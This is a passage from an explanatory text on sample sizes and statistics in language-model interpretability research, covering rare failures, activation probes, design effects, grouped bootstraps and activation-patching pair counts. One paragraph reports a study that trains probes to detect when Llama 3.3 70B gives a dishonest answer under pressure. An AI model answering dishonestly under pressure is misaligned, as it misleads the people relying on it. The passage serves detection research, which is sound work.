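Identifying which of several correlated features matters is much harder, as with the hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues re-examined. Using sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations doesn't make up for a small sample either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) varied the training data from 2 to 1,024 examples and found no average improvement from adding probes on these features.

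A corrected p-value also does not measure whether the explanation is right. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Running the whole analysis on such a network is a useful control that more examples cannot replace.

### When failures are rare

If a model makes an error in 0.2% of its steps, as on the Boolean expressions studied for reasoning errors, collecting 200 errors takes an average of 200/0.002 = 100,000 steps. The count varies by chance, so a researcher who wants to be 95% sure of reaching 200 needs about 112,000. The labels also have to be very accurate. Mislabeling just 0.2% of the correct steps as errors would add about 200 successes to the failure group, making up half of it.

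A model that rarely makes an error on any one step can still fail most long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes just over a thousand moves with ten disks and just over a million with twenty. With a 0.2% chance of error per step, a model would complete a thousand steps correctly only about 14% of the time. Failed attempts at such tasks are easy to collect, but finding the first wrong step in each takes extra work.

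A detector can work with far fewer than 200 failures. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with as few as one example of the rare class. The tasks were to detect spam from Gemma 2 9B's activations and to detect when Llama 3.3 70B gave a dishonest answer under pressure. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared training on equal numbers of both classes with training on the same few rare examples and many common ones (1,750 legitimate emails or 340 honest answers).

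| Positive examples | Gain in AUROC from many negatives, spam | Gain, honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

These figures are probably inflated, because they are averages over the five probes that scored highest with one to ten positives. The gain didn't clearly extend to spam in text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 with few positives and fell by 0.011 with more. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the researchers kept only emails that the model could already classify correctly.

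Adding one spam email written by GPT-4o-mini for each real one improved the probes about as much as doubling the number of real examples would have. Performance got worse when synthetic emails expanded the dataset to ten or twenty times its original size, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the generated text.

Researchers can also search for failures more efficiently. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal representations to periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event. This makes estimates of the event's probability more efficient. But a researcher who compared the activations of failures found this way would have to correct for the selection, because the search favours failures whose internal representations already look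 suspicious.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

Sampling more attempts at the same problems is a cheap way to get more runs, but those runs are not independent. If a model fails a problem once, it will probably fail it again, and the second failure adds little information about failures in general. Kish's design effect, a formula from survey statistics that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, measures the loss. With $m$ attempts at each problem and a correlation of $\rho$ between them,

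$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m - 1), \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Suppose a researcher samples 20 attempts at each of 100 problems, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The design effect is 10.5, so the 2,000 runs carry about as much information as 190 independent ones. Doubling the attempts to 40 per problem raises that number only to 195, while doubling the number of problems raises it to 381. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors that account for such groups were in some cases more than three times as large as naive ones. A threefold increase means that the effective sample size is about a ninth of the apparent one.

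The usual remedy is to resample by problem. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new datasets from the original one with replacement. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws whole groups, so each new dataset contains either all attempts at a problem or none. This method needs enough groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as a standard minimum. The keys audit has too few groups if the claim is about how objects in general affect the model, because its 300 prompts contain only eight objects.

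Training and test data should also be split by problem. If attempts at one problem end up on both sides, a probe can identify the problem and predict its usual outcome, which inflates the score. With matched pairs, the same mistake can lower the score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 0.244, well below chance, after a random split. For many test examples, the training set contained a near-copy with the opposite label. Splitting by example raised accuracy at the same layer to 0.56.

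Within-problem comparisons still require repeated attempts at each problem, although many of these attempts go unused. Kirin sampled 8,000 answers to 2,000 GSM8K problems, and about 95% of the usable answers were correct. Only 93 problems had both a right and a wrong answer. They gave 253 pairs, too few to tell whether the probe did better than chance. Problems that the model solves about half the time are the most useful for these comparisons.

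### How many pairs to patch

Turning one wrong answer into a right one with a patch, under suitable controls, shows that the patched activation can affect that output, but it is little evidence of how often the same thing happens. If a repair works in both of two cases, like the two corrected arithmetic steps, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 16% to 100%, even if the researcher chose the cases at random. If it works in 30 out of 30, the lower end is 88%. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 independent failures. If a targeted patch fixes 30% of failures and a random one fixes 10%, a researcher needs about 60 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

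A moderate number of pairs may be enough to estimate the average effect of one component. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exact patching effects for the connections between components in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. At that ratio, 25 independent pairs give a standard error of 10% of the mean, and 100 pairs give 5%. With a fast gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, and in those cases the same precision takes more than four times as many pairs.

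A list of the important components is less stable than these averages suggest. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits, the sets of connections responsible for a behaviour, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They used gradient-based estimates on resampled data, and pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.56. Many connections have effects close to the cutoff, so a small change in the sample moves them in or out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Resampling reuses the same prompts, so it measures the instability but doesn't reduce it.

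Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't extend a result to other prompts, partly because a component's effect can depend on the state of other components. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found that such interactions made some parts of GPT-2's circuit for naming the recipient look more important than they were and hid others completely. A thousand pairs that swap names within one sentence template can measure a component's effect in that template very precisely, but they count as only one sample for a claim about other sentences.
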